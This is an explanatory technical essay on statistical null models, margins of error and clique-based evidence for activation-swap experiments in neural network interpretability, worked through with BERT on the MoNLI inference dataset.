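# Statistical null models for evidence from pairwise activation swaps in neural networks

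## Swapping activations between inputs, and the graph of results

In mechanistic interpretability, AI researchers try to work out which algorithm a trained neural network runs. One of their standard experiments is the activation swap. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal numbers with those from a different input, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Repeating this for every pair of inputs in a dataset gives a very large table of successes and failures. Researchers often turn this table into a graph in which each point is an input and a line joins two inputs if their swaps gave the predicted results.

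Such a graph can look impressive even when the proposed algorithm is wrong. If the network has only two possible answers, a swap that scrambles its output will still match the prediction about half the time. A swap that does nothing will match whenever the prediction was "no change". So we need to compare the graph with a precise account of the results that a false hypothesis would produce. Statisticians call this a null model, and several quite different ones are available for activation swaps.

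### What a swap does to the computation

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list for the next layer, until the last layer produces the output. The numbers passed between layers are the network's activations. They weren't designed to be readable, but a researcher can record them exactly and overwrite any of them.

The running example uses BERT, an early language model that is small by today's standards. BERT splits a text into tokens (roughly, words) and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each token at each of 12 layers. A site is a location in the network, such as layer 3 above the word *car*. A site can also be smaller than a whole vector, such as a few directions within it.

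A swap needs a site in the network and two inputs, called the source and the base. The researcher runs the network on the source input and records the activations at the site, then runs it on the base input, replaces the activations at the site with the recorded ones, and lets the run finish. The swap can change only what depends on the site, so anything the network computes before or alongside the site still comes from the base input. The technical name for this is interchange intervention, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives activation patching as another name.

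### A task with a hidden variable

The method of building a graph from swaps goes back to Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, and so does the task that will serve as the example here. The task is a kind of natural language inference: given two sentences, decide whether the first makes the second true. If it does, the answer is "entailment"; if not, "neutral". (The literature calls the second sentence "the hypothesis". That is unlucky, because the word is also needed for claims about the network, so "second sentence" will have to do.)

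Their dataset, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), has 2,678 examples. Geiger and colleagues took sentences from an existing collection and replaced a noun in each with a broader or narrower term from the dictionary database WordNet, such as *flowers* for *plants*. Each pair of original and altered sentences gave two examples, one in each order. In 1,202 of the examples, the noun is negated, which reverses the direction of implication. Someone in a taxi is in a car, but people who are not playing sitars may well be playing another instrument.

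A very short algorithm solves the whole dataset:

1. Find the relation between the two substituted words: narrower-to-broader or broader-to-narrower.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the relation.
3. Answer "entailment" if the result is narrower-to-broader, and "neutral" otherwise.

The word relation in step 1 is the hidden variable. The output does not show it directly, because the "not" may have reversed it.

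After training on general inference data, BERT scored 94.4% on the examples without negation and 2.2% on those with it, which is about what it would score by ignoring the word "not". Further training on some of the negated examples raised the second score to 90.0%, measured on test examples whose substituted words had not appeared in that further training. These scores alone cannot establish whether BERT now runs the three-step algorithm. Geiger and colleagues called this evidence weak because nothing formally connects success on such a test to any particular internal structure.

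Finding the word relation in the network's activations does not show that later layers use it. Probes, small classifiers that try to read a variable off the activations, were trained at 36 sites: the two substituted words and a marker at the start of the input, at all 12 layers. They recovered the relation well at 34 of these sites. A swap tests whether later layers use the information at a site, because it changes the activation there and leaves the rest of the input alone.

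### Predicting the result

A hypothesis here is a small algorithm with named variables, specific enough to predict an output after someone changes one of them. Formally, it is a causal model, and if the network matches it, the hypothesis is called a causal abstraction of the network. An alignment assigns each variable to a site. For MoNLI, the hypothesis is the three-step algorithm, and the alignment that Geiger and colleagues settled on put the word relation at layer 3, above the substituted word of the second sentence.

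The researcher does not need to know how the activations encode the relation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats the site's activations on any input as representing the variable's value on that input. If two inputs give identical activations at the site but different values of the variable, the same activations would have to represent both values, so the hypothesis fails under that alignment.

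With the alignment fixed, the prediction for MoNLI is simple. Write *i* for the base input and *j* for the source:

- if *i* and *j* have the same word relation, the output for *i* stays as it was;
- if their word relations differ, the output for *i* reverses.

A swap succeeds when the network's output equals the prediction. We can work through some swaps with the five inputs below. The taxi and sitar sentences are MoNLI examples from Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper, and the plants and flowers sentences come from their 2020 paper. The last row reverses the taxi example, as the dataset's construction does.

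| Input | First sentence | Second sentence | Word relation | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taxi | A man is talking to someone in a taxi. | … in a car. | narrower-to-broader | entailment |
| sitars | The people are not playing sitars. | … instruments. | narrower-to-broader | neutral |
| plants | The three children are not holding plants. | … flowers. | broader-to-narrower | entailment |
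| flowers | The three children are not holding flowers. | … plants. | narrower-to-broader | neutral |
| car | A man is talking to someone in a car. | … in a taxi. | broader-to-narrower | neutral |

Suppose *plants* is the base and *taxi* is the source. Without a swap, the algorithm finds broader-to-narrower, reverses it because of the "not", and answers "entailment". The swap replaces this relation with narrower-to-broader. The "not" in the base sentences remains, so the algorithm reverses the new relation and answers "neutral". This prediction is demanding because *plants* and *taxi* both have "entailment" as their own answer. The output would stay at "entailment" if the site had no influence, and also if the site held the finished answer, because the swap would then copy "entailment" from *taxi*.

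If *plants* remains the base and *car* is the source, the answer should stay "entailment", because both have the relation broader-to-narrower and the swap replaces the value with an equal one. A site that holds the finished answer would fail this test, since the swap would change the output to "neutral", but a site with no influence on the output would pass.

A single successful swap is also stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. An explainer from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that it adds the first two first. If so, the network should compute an intermediate sum of 4 for the input 1, 3, 5 and 9 for the input 4, 5, 6. Replacing the 4 with the 9 in the first run should then change the output to 9 + 5 = 14, which the network would be unlikely to produce by chance. In MoNLI, chance gives the right answer half the time, so it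 takes many swaps to support the hypothesis.

### Building the graph

The researcher first drops every input that the network gets wrong without a swap. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bucketing the Good Apples* that this separates failures of the interpretation from ordinary failures at the task. When there are only two possible answers, keeping these inputs causes a worse problem, because a swap that has no effect can count as a success. Suppose the network wrongly answers "neutral" on a base input, and the hypothesis predicts that a swap will change the correct answer, "entailment", to "neutral". If the site has no influence, the network still answers "neutral", which matches the prediction. The 2020 definition, read literally, already guards against this. It requires the prediction to hold for all *i* and *j* in a set, including when they are the same input, and swapping an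 input's activations for its own succeeds only if the network was already right.

Next the researcher runs every ordered pair of the remaining inputs, since putting activations from *taxi* into *plants* is a different experiment from putting those from *plants* into *taxi*. The researcher then compares each output with its prediction. The table below shows these comparisons for the five inputs, with made-up outcomes. "Flip" and "hold" are the predictions, and the mark shows whether the network's output agreed.

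| Base ↓ / Source → | taxi | sitars | plants | flowers | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **taxi** | – | hold ✓ | flip ✓ | hold ✓ | flip ✗ |
| **sitars** | hold ✓ | – | flip ✓ | hold ✓ | flip ✗ |
| **plants** | flip ✓ | flip ✓ | – | flip ✓ | hold ✓ |
| **flowers** | hold ✓ | hold ✓ | flip ✓ | – | flip ✗ |
| **car** | flip ✓ | flip ✗ | hold ✓ | flip ✓ | – |

Finally come the lines, or edges. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, join two inputs if and only if both ordered pairs succeed, and Li and colleagues keep that rule in their current version, where the result has the name interchangeability graph. (If the hypothesis has several variables, they require success for every one of them.) The swap of *taxi* into *car* worked and the swap of *car* into *taxi* did not, so there is no edge between the two. Seven of the ten possible edges survive:

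```
   taxi --------- sitars
     | \          / |
     |    \    /    |
     |      \/      |
     |      /\      |
     |    /    \    |
     | /          \ |
  flowers ------- plants ------- car
```

Two inputs are joined only if swaps between them succeed in both directions. In a fully joined set, every swap between two members therefore succeeds, so the hypothesis holds without exception on those inputs. *Taxi*, *sitars*, *plants* and *flowers* form such a set.

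The all-or-nothing graph loses some information, because a pair of inputs gets no edge whether one swap failed or both did. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) keeps this information by giving each edge a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, according to how many of the two swaps succeed. In the example, these weights average 0.8, which equals the share of the 20 swaps that succeeded, while the all-or-nothing graph has an edge density of 0.7.

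### Swaps that should change the answer

The "hold" cells in the table are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the "flip" cells. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues called a pair "impactful" if the hypothesis predicts that the swap changes the output. In MoNLI these are the pairs with different word relations, and they are impactful in both directions. Under other hypotheses, a pair can be impactful in only one direction. For example, if the hypothesis has the form "(a and b) or c" and the variable is the value of "a and b", a swap into a base where c is true can never change the output, but the reverse swap may.

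Why is success on a non-impactful pair weak evidence? Because an inert site, one whose replacement never changes the output, succeeds on every such pair. Put an inert site through the five-input example and it gets all 8 "hold" swaps right and all 12 "flip" swaps wrong, a success rate of 40% for a site that does nothing. On the full dataset it would do better. Each substitution in MoNLI gives one example of each relation, so about half of all pairs share a relation, and an inert site would succeed on about half of all swaps. (That figure follows from the way the dataset was made and is not one that the paper reports; it assumes that the network answers every unswapped example correctly.)

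The graph shows the problem more clearly than the percentage does. Even with an inert site, *taxi*, *sitars* and *flowers* are all joined to each other, and *plants* is joined to *car*. Both groups are perfect sets under the edge rule, but they are not evidence that the site contributes to the answer. Geiger and colleagues recognized this problem in 2020 and accepted a set only if it contained both word relations. Otherwise, no swap within the set would change the output, and the site might play no part in producing the answer.

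"Hold" swaps, where the hypothesis predicts no change, still provide weak evidence. The hypothesis predicted no change when *car* was swapped into *plants*, and a site that carried the finished answer would have failed this test. "Hold" swaps test whether the site carries something more than the variable, but they cannot show that it carries the variable. In the made-up table, the network passed all 8 "hold" swaps and 8 of the 12 "flip" swaps, so 67% is a fairer summary than 80% of how well the hypothesis did when it predicted a change.

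Even a 100% success rate on swaps does not rule out other explanations. Geiger and colleagues used an optimiser to find the best site in a BERT trained on MoNLI, and reached 100% success. They then found that the site divided almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

### The vocabulary of testing

A null model is a precise account of how the results would arise if the hypothesis were false. To use one, an analyst picks a test statistic, a single number computed from the results, such as the share of swaps that succeed. The p-value is the probability that the null model produces a statistic at least as high as the real one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes this scheme for interpretability in general, with null models made by randomising the network or shuffling labels. It estimates the p-value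 by counting. If 3 of 99 random versions score at least as high as the real network, the estimated p-value is (3 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 4%. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the test from being too lenient.

If a test passes every hypothesis with a p-value of 5% or less, its false-positive rate, the probability that it passes a false hypothesis, is at most 5%. This bound holds only for hypotheses that are false in the way the null model describes. For example, a null model that treats outputs as coin flips does not limit how often the test passes false hypotheses about an inert site, because the results there are not random. The power of a test is the probability that it passes a true hypothesis.

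Someone relying on a passed hypothesis wants to know the false-confidence rate, which is the share of passed hypotheses that are false. The false-positive rate and the power aren't enough to calculate it, because it also depends on how many of the candidates were false to start with. Suppose 90 of 100 candidate hypotheses are false, the false-positive rate is 5% and the power is 50%. On average, 4.5 false hypotheses and 5 true ones pass, so nearly half of those that pass are false.

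### From millions of results to one judgement

With *n* inputs there are *n*(*n* − 1) swaps between different inputs, or roughly *n*². The 1,000 inputs Geiger and colleagues sampled in their 2021 study gave a million ordered pairs, and the full MoNLI dataset requires about 7 million swaps for a single site. The results are far from independent because each input takes part in 2(*n* − 1) swaps, so one unusual input can make thousands of swaps fail. In the five-input table, for example, all four failures involve *car*.

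A researcher still has to use all these results to judge one hypothesis. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a 70% success rate means that the analysis is mostly right, or whether the hypothesis could still be "a completely misleading explanation" of the network. The average success rate isn't enough to decide, because it is the same whether the failures are scattered evenly or confined to one kind of input.

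One alternative is to look for the largest clique, a set of inputs in which every pair is joined by an edge. The largest clique that Geiger and colleagues reported for MoNLI had 98 of the 2,678 examples. Another is to look for a near-clique, which can have a few missing edges. Li and colleagues require at least 98% of the possible edges to be present. On the toy graph, the success rate is 80%, and the largest clique contains four of the five inputs. The largest near-clique at a 98% threshold is the same four, since adding *car* would leave only 70% of the possible edges. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what a false hypothesis would have scored.

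## The average success rate and its margin of error

The simplest summary of a table of swaps is the success rate, which is the number of swaps that succeed divided by the number tested. A full table of *n* inputs has *n*(*n* − 1) swaps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, named this rate interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. Their formula divides by *n*² because it also counts swaps of each input with itself. Those extra swaps always succeed if the researcher has first dropped the inputs that the network gets wrong. They would raise the success rate of the five-input table above from 80% to 84%, but with 1,000 inputs they add at most a tenth of a percentage point.

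### All pairs or only impactful pairs

A stricter version counts only the impactful pairs, where the swap should change the output. The two versions can differ widely, as they do for a tiny network from the same paper. It has two true-or-false inputs, *a* and *b*, and should output "true" only if both are true. With true counted as 1 and false as 0, one internal unit computes 0.45*a* + 0.05*b* and the other computes 0.05*a* + 0.5*b*. The network outputs "true" if the two units add up to more than 1, which gives the correct answer for all four possible inputs.

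The hypothesis is that the first unit carries *a* and the second carries *b*. This is nearly correct, but each unit also contains a trace of the other input, and the network needs both traces to exceed the threshold. Suppose the base is (false, true) and the first unit's value comes from (true, false). The hypothesis predicts "true", because the swap makes *a* true and *b* is already true. But the units now hold 0.45 and 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so the network outputs "false".

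Each unit has 16 ordered pairs, including inputs swapped with themselves. Geiger and colleagues found 6 failures in the 32 swaps, a success rate of 81.25%. The paper doesn't break the failures down by type, but they follow from the weights it gives:

| Prediction | Swaps | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| output stays the same | 24 | 22 |
| "true" becomes "false" | 4 | 4 |
| "false" becomes "true" | 4 | 0 |

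On the impactful pairs alone, the success rate is only 50%. The network fails every time a swap should turn "false" into "true".

The overall rate is a weighted mix of the rates on impactful and non-impactful pairs, so the same figure can describe very different results. If half of all pairs are impactful, as in MoNLI, an overall success rate of 80% is compatible with anything from 60% to 100% on the impactful ones. (The rate that a false hypothesis can reach is a separate problem, and a later section deals with it.)

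In their 2021 study of a more complex inference dataset, Geiger and colleagues calculated success rates from impactful pairs alone and reported them next to the sizes of the largest cliques. The paper that named IIA, which was about training networks to make swaps succeed, introduced the average over all pairs. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues used this average to grade imperfect matches, reasoning that networks trained on complex tasks are unlikely to fit any hypothesis exactly. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to Alpaca, a large language model, and *PLOT* (2026) still defines IIA as the fraction of tested pairs that agree. Asiaee writes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) that researchers typically sample a few thousand pairs and report one number without a margin of error.

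The average success rate depends on which swaps the researcher samples. The 2025 definition by Geiger and colleagues makes IIA an expected value over a probability distribution of swaps, and Pîslar and colleagues point out that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which swaps to test. A researcher could, for example, restrict the average to impactful pairs. In an experiment by Asiaee, the choice of swaps made a large difference. The experiment compressed one layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256, then swapped random subsets of the 256 units between two images. The compressed and original networks gave the same answer 98.4% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

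### Why the pairs are not independent

With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, or 999,000 swaps. The pairs aren't independent, because one unusual input, like *car* in the five-input table, can affect all 999 of its pairs. The success rate's margin of error can therefore be larger than the very small one that independent pairs would give.

Social scientists have the same problem with data on pairs of countries or people. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, give the example of a country that changes its leader, which may alter its relations with every other country in the data. If an analyst treats the pairs as independent, they count this one event many times. Similarly, in a swap table, a sentence with a rare word that the network represents unusually might affect every swap that involves that sentence.

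We can work out how much this matters. Give each pair the score of 0, 0.5 or 1 that Pîslar and colleagues use as an edge weight, so that the average score is the success rate. The variance of this average is

[2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] · [2(*n* − 2)·ζ₁ + ζ₂]

where ζ is the Greek letter zeta. The second term, ζ₂, is the variance of a single pair's score. For ζ₁, imagine testing each input with every partner it could possibly have, and write down its average score. The variance of these averages from one input to another is ζ₁. If all inputs do equally well on average, it is zero.

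Hoeffding (1948), in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, derived the variance of averages like this one, called U-statistics. Ferguson's (2005) lecture notes, *U-Statistics*, give a short derivation. The variance of an average is the sum of the covariances between all its terms, divided by the square of the number of terms. The covariance of a pair's score with itself is ζ₂. Two pairs with no input in common are independent, so their covariance is zero. Two pairs with one input in common are related only through that input's average score, so their covariance is ζ₁, and each pair shares exactly one input with 2(*n* − 2) others. Adding these up gives the formula. Aronow and colleagues split the variance in the same way, into a part specific to each pair and a part due to shared members.

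### A worked case

Suppose a researcher tests all pairs of 1,000 inputs and finds a success rate near 0.5. For simplicity, assume the two swaps in a pair always have the same result. A single pair's score is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, and ζ₂ is 0.25. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of √(0.25 / 499,500), or 0.0007.

Now suppose that the inputs' average success rates have a standard deviation of 0.1, a value chosen for illustration and not measured in any of these studies. Most inputs then succeed with between 30% and 70% of their partners. ζ₁ is 0.01, and the bracket in the formula becomes 1,996 × 0.01 + 0.25, or 20.21, almost all of it from the first term. The standard error is 0.0064, nine times the naive figure. If the two swaps in a pair had unrelated results, ζ₂ would be about 0.125, and the standard error would fall only to 0.0063.

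The 499,500 pairs are therefore worth about 6,200 independent ones. Under the same assumptions, we can compare a few ways of collecting the data:

| Data | Pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inputs, all pairs, wrongly treated as independent | 499,500 | 0.0007 |
| 1,000 inputs, all pairs | 499,500 | 0.0064 |
| 10,000 inputs, each used in one pair | 5,000 | 0.0071 |
| 1,000 inputs, each used in one pair | 500 | 0.022 |

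With only 1,000 inputs, testing every pair is worthwhile because it cuts the error from 0.022 to 0.0064. But a researcher with plenty of inputs who wants only the average can get nearly the same precision from 1% of the swaps by using fresh inputs for each pair. When every pair is tested, the standard error for large *n* is close to 2√(ζ₁/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many inputs and sixteen times as many swaps.

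Asiaee's confidence intervals assume that each test uses a fresh random draw of inputs. Some versions remain valid even if a researcher checks the results repeatedly. The intervals would be too narrow for 5,000 pairs drawn from a pool of only 1,000 inputs. In the worked case, the standard error for such pairs would be about 0.0095, while the formula for independent pairs gives 0.0071.

All these margins describe uncertainty about inputs that the researcher has not tested. If the researcher only wants to know how often swaps succeed among these 1,000 inputs, and has run every swap, the success rate is exact because the network always gives the same result for the same swap.

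ζ₁ can also be zero when the graph is far from random. Suppose the inputs fall into two equally common groups, and swaps succeed within a group but never between groups. An inert site produces this pattern on MoNLI. Every input succeeds with half of its partners, so ζ₁ is zero and the standard error falls back to 0.0007. Ferguson calls such cases degenerate and shows that the average no longer follows a bell curve. Here the average can't fall below 0.4995 but can rise further above 0.5. A researcher could therefore report a success rate of 50.0%, give or take 0.1 or 0.2 points, for an inert site.

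### Resampling inputs

In practice nobody knows ζ₁ in advance. One way to estimate the margin of error is the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the existing one. With pairwise data, the researcher should resample inputs and not pairs:

1. Draw *n* inputs at random from the original *n*, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Look up the results for every pair of the drawn inputs, leaving out pairs that consist of an input and its own copy.
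3. Calculate the success rate.
4. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times, and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

This needs no new swaps, because the results are already in the table.

In the five-input table, every failure involves *car*, so it matters whether we resample inputs or swaps. If we draw five inputs with replacement, *car* is missing about 33% of the time, and the success rate is then 100%. If we draw 20 individual swaps with replacement, the success rate is 100% only about 1% of the time, because this method treats *car*'s failures as unrelated to each other.

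Aronow and colleagues estimate the variance directly, without resampling. For a plain average, each pair's deviation from the overall rate is multiplied by the deviation of every other pair that shares an input with it. These products are added together, along with each pair's own squared deviation, and the sum is divided by the square of the number of pairs. In simulations with 20 to 150 units, this estimate quickly approached the true error, and Aronow and colleagues considered it reliable from about 50 to 100 units. Methods that ignore the shared members "grossly understate" the error. The calculation also works for ordered pairs, so a researcher can use both swaps without averaging them first.

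Both methods assume that the inputs themselves are independent, but often they aren't. In MoNLI, for example, the *taxi* and *car* examples contain the same two sentences in opposite orders. Resampling these two examples together would be safer, and resampling all examples from the same original sentence together would be safer still.

The margin of error matters most when researchers compare success rates, for example between two layers. They should run the same swaps at both layers and analyse the differences, since an input that is difficult at one layer may well be difficult at the other. Asiaee used this paired approach to compare two ways of compressing the digit network and found a difference of 3.3 percentage points. The simplest interval had a margin of 6.7 points, too wide to tell the methods apart, but an interval that adjusts to the variance of the data had a margin of 1.6 points,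 which was narrow enough.

### How much results vary from input to input

No study in this literature seems to report ζ₁ for a swap table. The closest evidence is in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), which studies circuits. A circuit is a small set of connections in a network that seem responsible for some behaviour. To find one, researchers usually run the network on an input and a corrupted version of it, replace the activation on one connection with its value from the corrupted run, and measure how much the output changes. They average this causal effect over a dataset and keep the connections with the largest averages.

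Méloux and colleagues first measured the effects exactly, one input at a time, in the language model GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. Exact measurement is slow, so researchers commonly approximate the effects with gradients. With one popular approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

They then tested whether this variation changes the circuits that researchers find. They used GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on three standard tasks: working out who receives an object in a sentence, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year. They made 100 new datasets by resampling the inputs with replacement, used each one to search for a circuit, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index. This index is the number of connections that two circuits share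 divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

The average index was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. The index varied a lot by model and task. In GPT-2 small, all 100 circuits for verb agreement were identical, while the index for the recipient task was 0.67. In the two Llama models, the index was between 0.33 and 0.42 for the recipient and date tasks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of the eight combinations of model and task that they list reaches it.

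Some of this instability may come from the resampling, which leaves out about 37% of the original inputs and repeats others. When Méloux and colleagues instead generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts, the average index rose to about 0.8. Many of the circuits are also very small. In a separate comparison of search settings, the instruction-tuned Llama's circuits for the recipient task had between 3 and 12 connections, so replacing one or two of them could lower the index sharply.

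Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits differed in structure, but in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of their performance. Swapping activations between frequent and rare words showed that the internal representations were interchangeable.

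Méloux and colleagues' measurements on single inputs are more relevant to the success rate than their finding that circuits are unstable. A researcher who tests a site chosen in advance does not have to select connections, so that instability does not carry over directly. The variation in causal effects makes it doubtful that all inputs behave alike. But it can't be used to estimate ζ₁, because each input had only one corrupted partner, so differences between inputs can't be separated from differences between pairs.

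### When gains cancel losses

Even a precise average can support a false hypothesis. The clearest documented cases involve causal scrubbing, a related method that also replaces activations with those from other inputs. The researcher makes only replacements that should not matter if the hypothesis is true, then checks whether the network's average error stays the same. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a post that tested the method on small programs with known workings, describes two false hypotheses that pass this check.

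In the first example, the input is two bits, and the correct answer is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The program returns the first bit, so it is right for 00 and 10 and wrong for 01 and 11. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. If that were true, replacing the first bit at random would make no difference, but it makes the output random, so the program is right half the time on every input. It does worse on the two inputs it used to get right and better on the two it used to get wrong. The average error was 0.50 before the replacements and 0.51 after, a difference probably due to sampling.

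That program was no better than guessing to begin with, but the same thing can happen to one that does much better. In the second example, the task is to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. The program computes the correct sum and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last number. Replacing that number at random changes the error as follows:

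| Last number | Share of cases | Error after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Shuffling the correct answers gives an error of 6, so comparing against random labels would not have exposed the problem either. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends checking the errors on individual inputs, where the failure is obvious.

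The success rate is safer in this respect because it compares each output with the one the hypothesis predicts and counts any mismatch as a failure, even if it brings the network closer to the correct answer. In the second example, the hypothesis predicts that the output will stay the same, but half of the replacements change it, so the success rate would be 50%. Dropping the inputs that the network gets wrong also helps, because the network makes no errors on the rest, which leaves no room for gains that could offset the losses.

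But the success rate doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few inputs or scattered. Suppose two networks are each tested on all pairs of 1,000 inputs, and each has a success rate of 81%. In the first, 100 of the inputs fail with every partner, and all pairs among the other 900 succeed. In the second, the failures are scattered at random. The variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.017 for the first network and 0.0006 for the second. The networks also differ in the success rates of individual inputs. In the first, 900 inputs succeed with about 90% of their partners and 100 with none, while in the second, nearly all inputs are within 3 or 4 points of 81%.

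A researcher should therefore at least plot the success rates of individual inputs alongside the average. This would show the 100 bad inputs, but not the two groups that an inert site creates, because every input there succeeds with half of its partners. Finding those groups requires checking which pairs of inputs succeed.

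## The largest fully consistent set of inputs

Clique size, unlike the success rate, depends on which inputs the successful swaps connect. It measures only the largest clique, which leaves out most of the graph. Geiger and colleagues relied on it in both 2020 and 2021.

### Why a clique is an exact fit

A set of tested inputs is a clique if and only if the hypothesis correctly predicts the output of every swap within the set. The largest clique is therefore the largest set of tested inputs on which the hypothesis has no exceptions.

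In 2021 Geiger and colleagues reported the largest clique with at least one impactful edge, instead of counting edges. An edge is impactful if at least one of its two swaps should change the output. They argued that the match between network and hypothesis holds "with full force" on a clique, while the total number of edges has no such theoretical grounding. They also argued that a clique with at least one impactful edge guarantees that the network uses the variable.

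Because every swap within a clique must succeed, a small fraction of failures can make the largest clique much smaller. Suppose 1,000 inputs form 500 couples, like *taxi* and *car* in MoNLI, and the only failure in each couple is one swap between its two members. Then 99.95% of all swaps succeed, but the largest clique has only 500 inputs because it can't include both members of any couple. Now suppose instead that 500 of the inputs fail with every partner, while the other 500 all succeed with each other. The largest clique again has 500 inputs, though only 25% of swaps succeed. Pîslar and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "too rigid", because one failed swap is enough to break a set.

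### Searching for a large clique

Checking that 98 inputs form a clique takes only 4,753 pair lookups, but finding the largest clique is much harder. There are more than 10¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 98 inputs from the 2,678 in MoNLI. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on every graph. Researchers therefore use heuristics that usually find a large clique but may miss the largest.

The 2020 study used a greedy algorithm, which removes one input at a time and never goes back. It treats an edge as causal if a swap behind it changes the network's output, and it has a threshold, α, for the number of causal edges:

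1. Start with the whole graph.
2. Remove the input with the fewest causal edges, then recount. Repeat until every remaining input has at least α causal edges.
3. Remove the input with the fewest edges of any kind, then recount. Repeat until the remaining inputs form a clique.
4. Try values of α from 1 to 10 and keep the best result.

(The paper's description of step 2 has the removals stop when some input has *fewer* than α causal edges. That would defeat the purpose of the step, so it is presumably a slip.)

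Step 2 prevents the algorithm from reporting a large clique for an inert site. An inert site has no causal edges, so the algorithm removes every input and finds nothing. Step 3 alone would return all the inputs with one of the two word relations, a clique of about 1,339.

On the five-input graph from earlier, *plants* has three causal edges, *taxi*, *sitars* and *flowers* have one each, and *car* has none. With α = 1, step 2 removes *car*, and the algorithm stops because the other four form a clique. With α = 2, step 2 removes *car* and then the three inputs with one causal edge. This leaves *plants* with no causal edges, so step 2 removes it too. Too high a threshold can therefore remove a valid clique, which is a reason to try several values of α.

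Step 3 of the algorithm can also miss the largest clique. For example, a graph might contain four inputs that are all joined to each other and to nothing else, so each has three edges. The other 20 inputs are split into two groups of ten, and each is joined to every input in the other group but to none in its own. These 20 inputs have ten edges each, but no three of them form a clique. Step 3 starts by deleting the clique of four, because its inputs have the fewest edges, and ends with a clique of two.

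A greedy search therefore gives a lower bound on the size of the largest clique. If it finds 98 inputs, the hypothesis fits those 98, but a larger clique may exist. When the cliques found in two graphs differ in size, the difference may arise because the search came closer to the maximum in one graph than in the other.

### The results for MoNLI

In 2020 Geiger and colleagues ran every MoNLI swap, about 7 million in total, at a single site in BERT. They had picked this site from 36 candidates after partial tests, a choice discussed in a later section. The greedy search found four separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 inputs. Geiger and colleagues noted that each clique had many pairs whose swaps changed the output, and that a graph with random edges would almost never contain cliques this large.

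Together the four cliques contain 245 inputs, about 9% of the dataset, but only 0.24% of the evidence (8,453 of the 3.6 million pairs). The paper does not give the success rate for the whole graph, so the other inputs might fail with almost every partner, or they might succeed with most partners and miss the cliques because of a few failed swaps.

The largest clique involves only 13 of the 69 distinct hyponyms, or narrower terms, in MoNLI. Geiger and colleagues took this as a sign that the clique "reflects a coherent semantic space" and is not a random sample. The word counts in their appendix support the second part. They list 33 words for the negated examples, and a random draw of 98 of those examples would include about 24 of the words on average. (This is a calculation from the published counts, not a figure from the paper. The full dataset has more words, so a draw from it would probably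 include more.)

The coherence may, however, come from shared words. Examples that share a word probably have similar activations at a site above that word, so their swaps are likely to succeed or fail together. If so, 98 inputs built around 13 words are closer to 13 independent observations than to 98. A site that stored the words' identities but not the relation between them could also produce clusters like these.

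Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds" the three-step algorithm. They did not claim that the embedding fails on the rest of the dataset, and gave four reasons why larger cliques might exist: they had run the full set of swaps at only one site, BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs, replacing whole vectors might be too crude, and the greedy search might have missed larger cliques. These reasons are fair, but they make the claim hard to refute, because a small clique never counts against the hypothesis.

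### The results for MQNLI

The 2021 study used a harder dataset, Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI). Its sentences follow a template with quantifiers such as *every* and *no*, and optional adjectives, adverbs and negation. Each pair of sentences is labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A BERT trained on the task scored 88%. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, scored 46%.

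The full algorithm for MQNLI works up a tree, comparing matching words in the two sentences, then matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences. Geiger and colleagues tested one intermediate variable at a time. The most successful variable was the relation between the two object noun phrases. For instance, if the first sentence has "odd idea" where the second has "idea", the relation is narrower-to-broader. This variable depends on four words, an adjective and a noun from each sentence.

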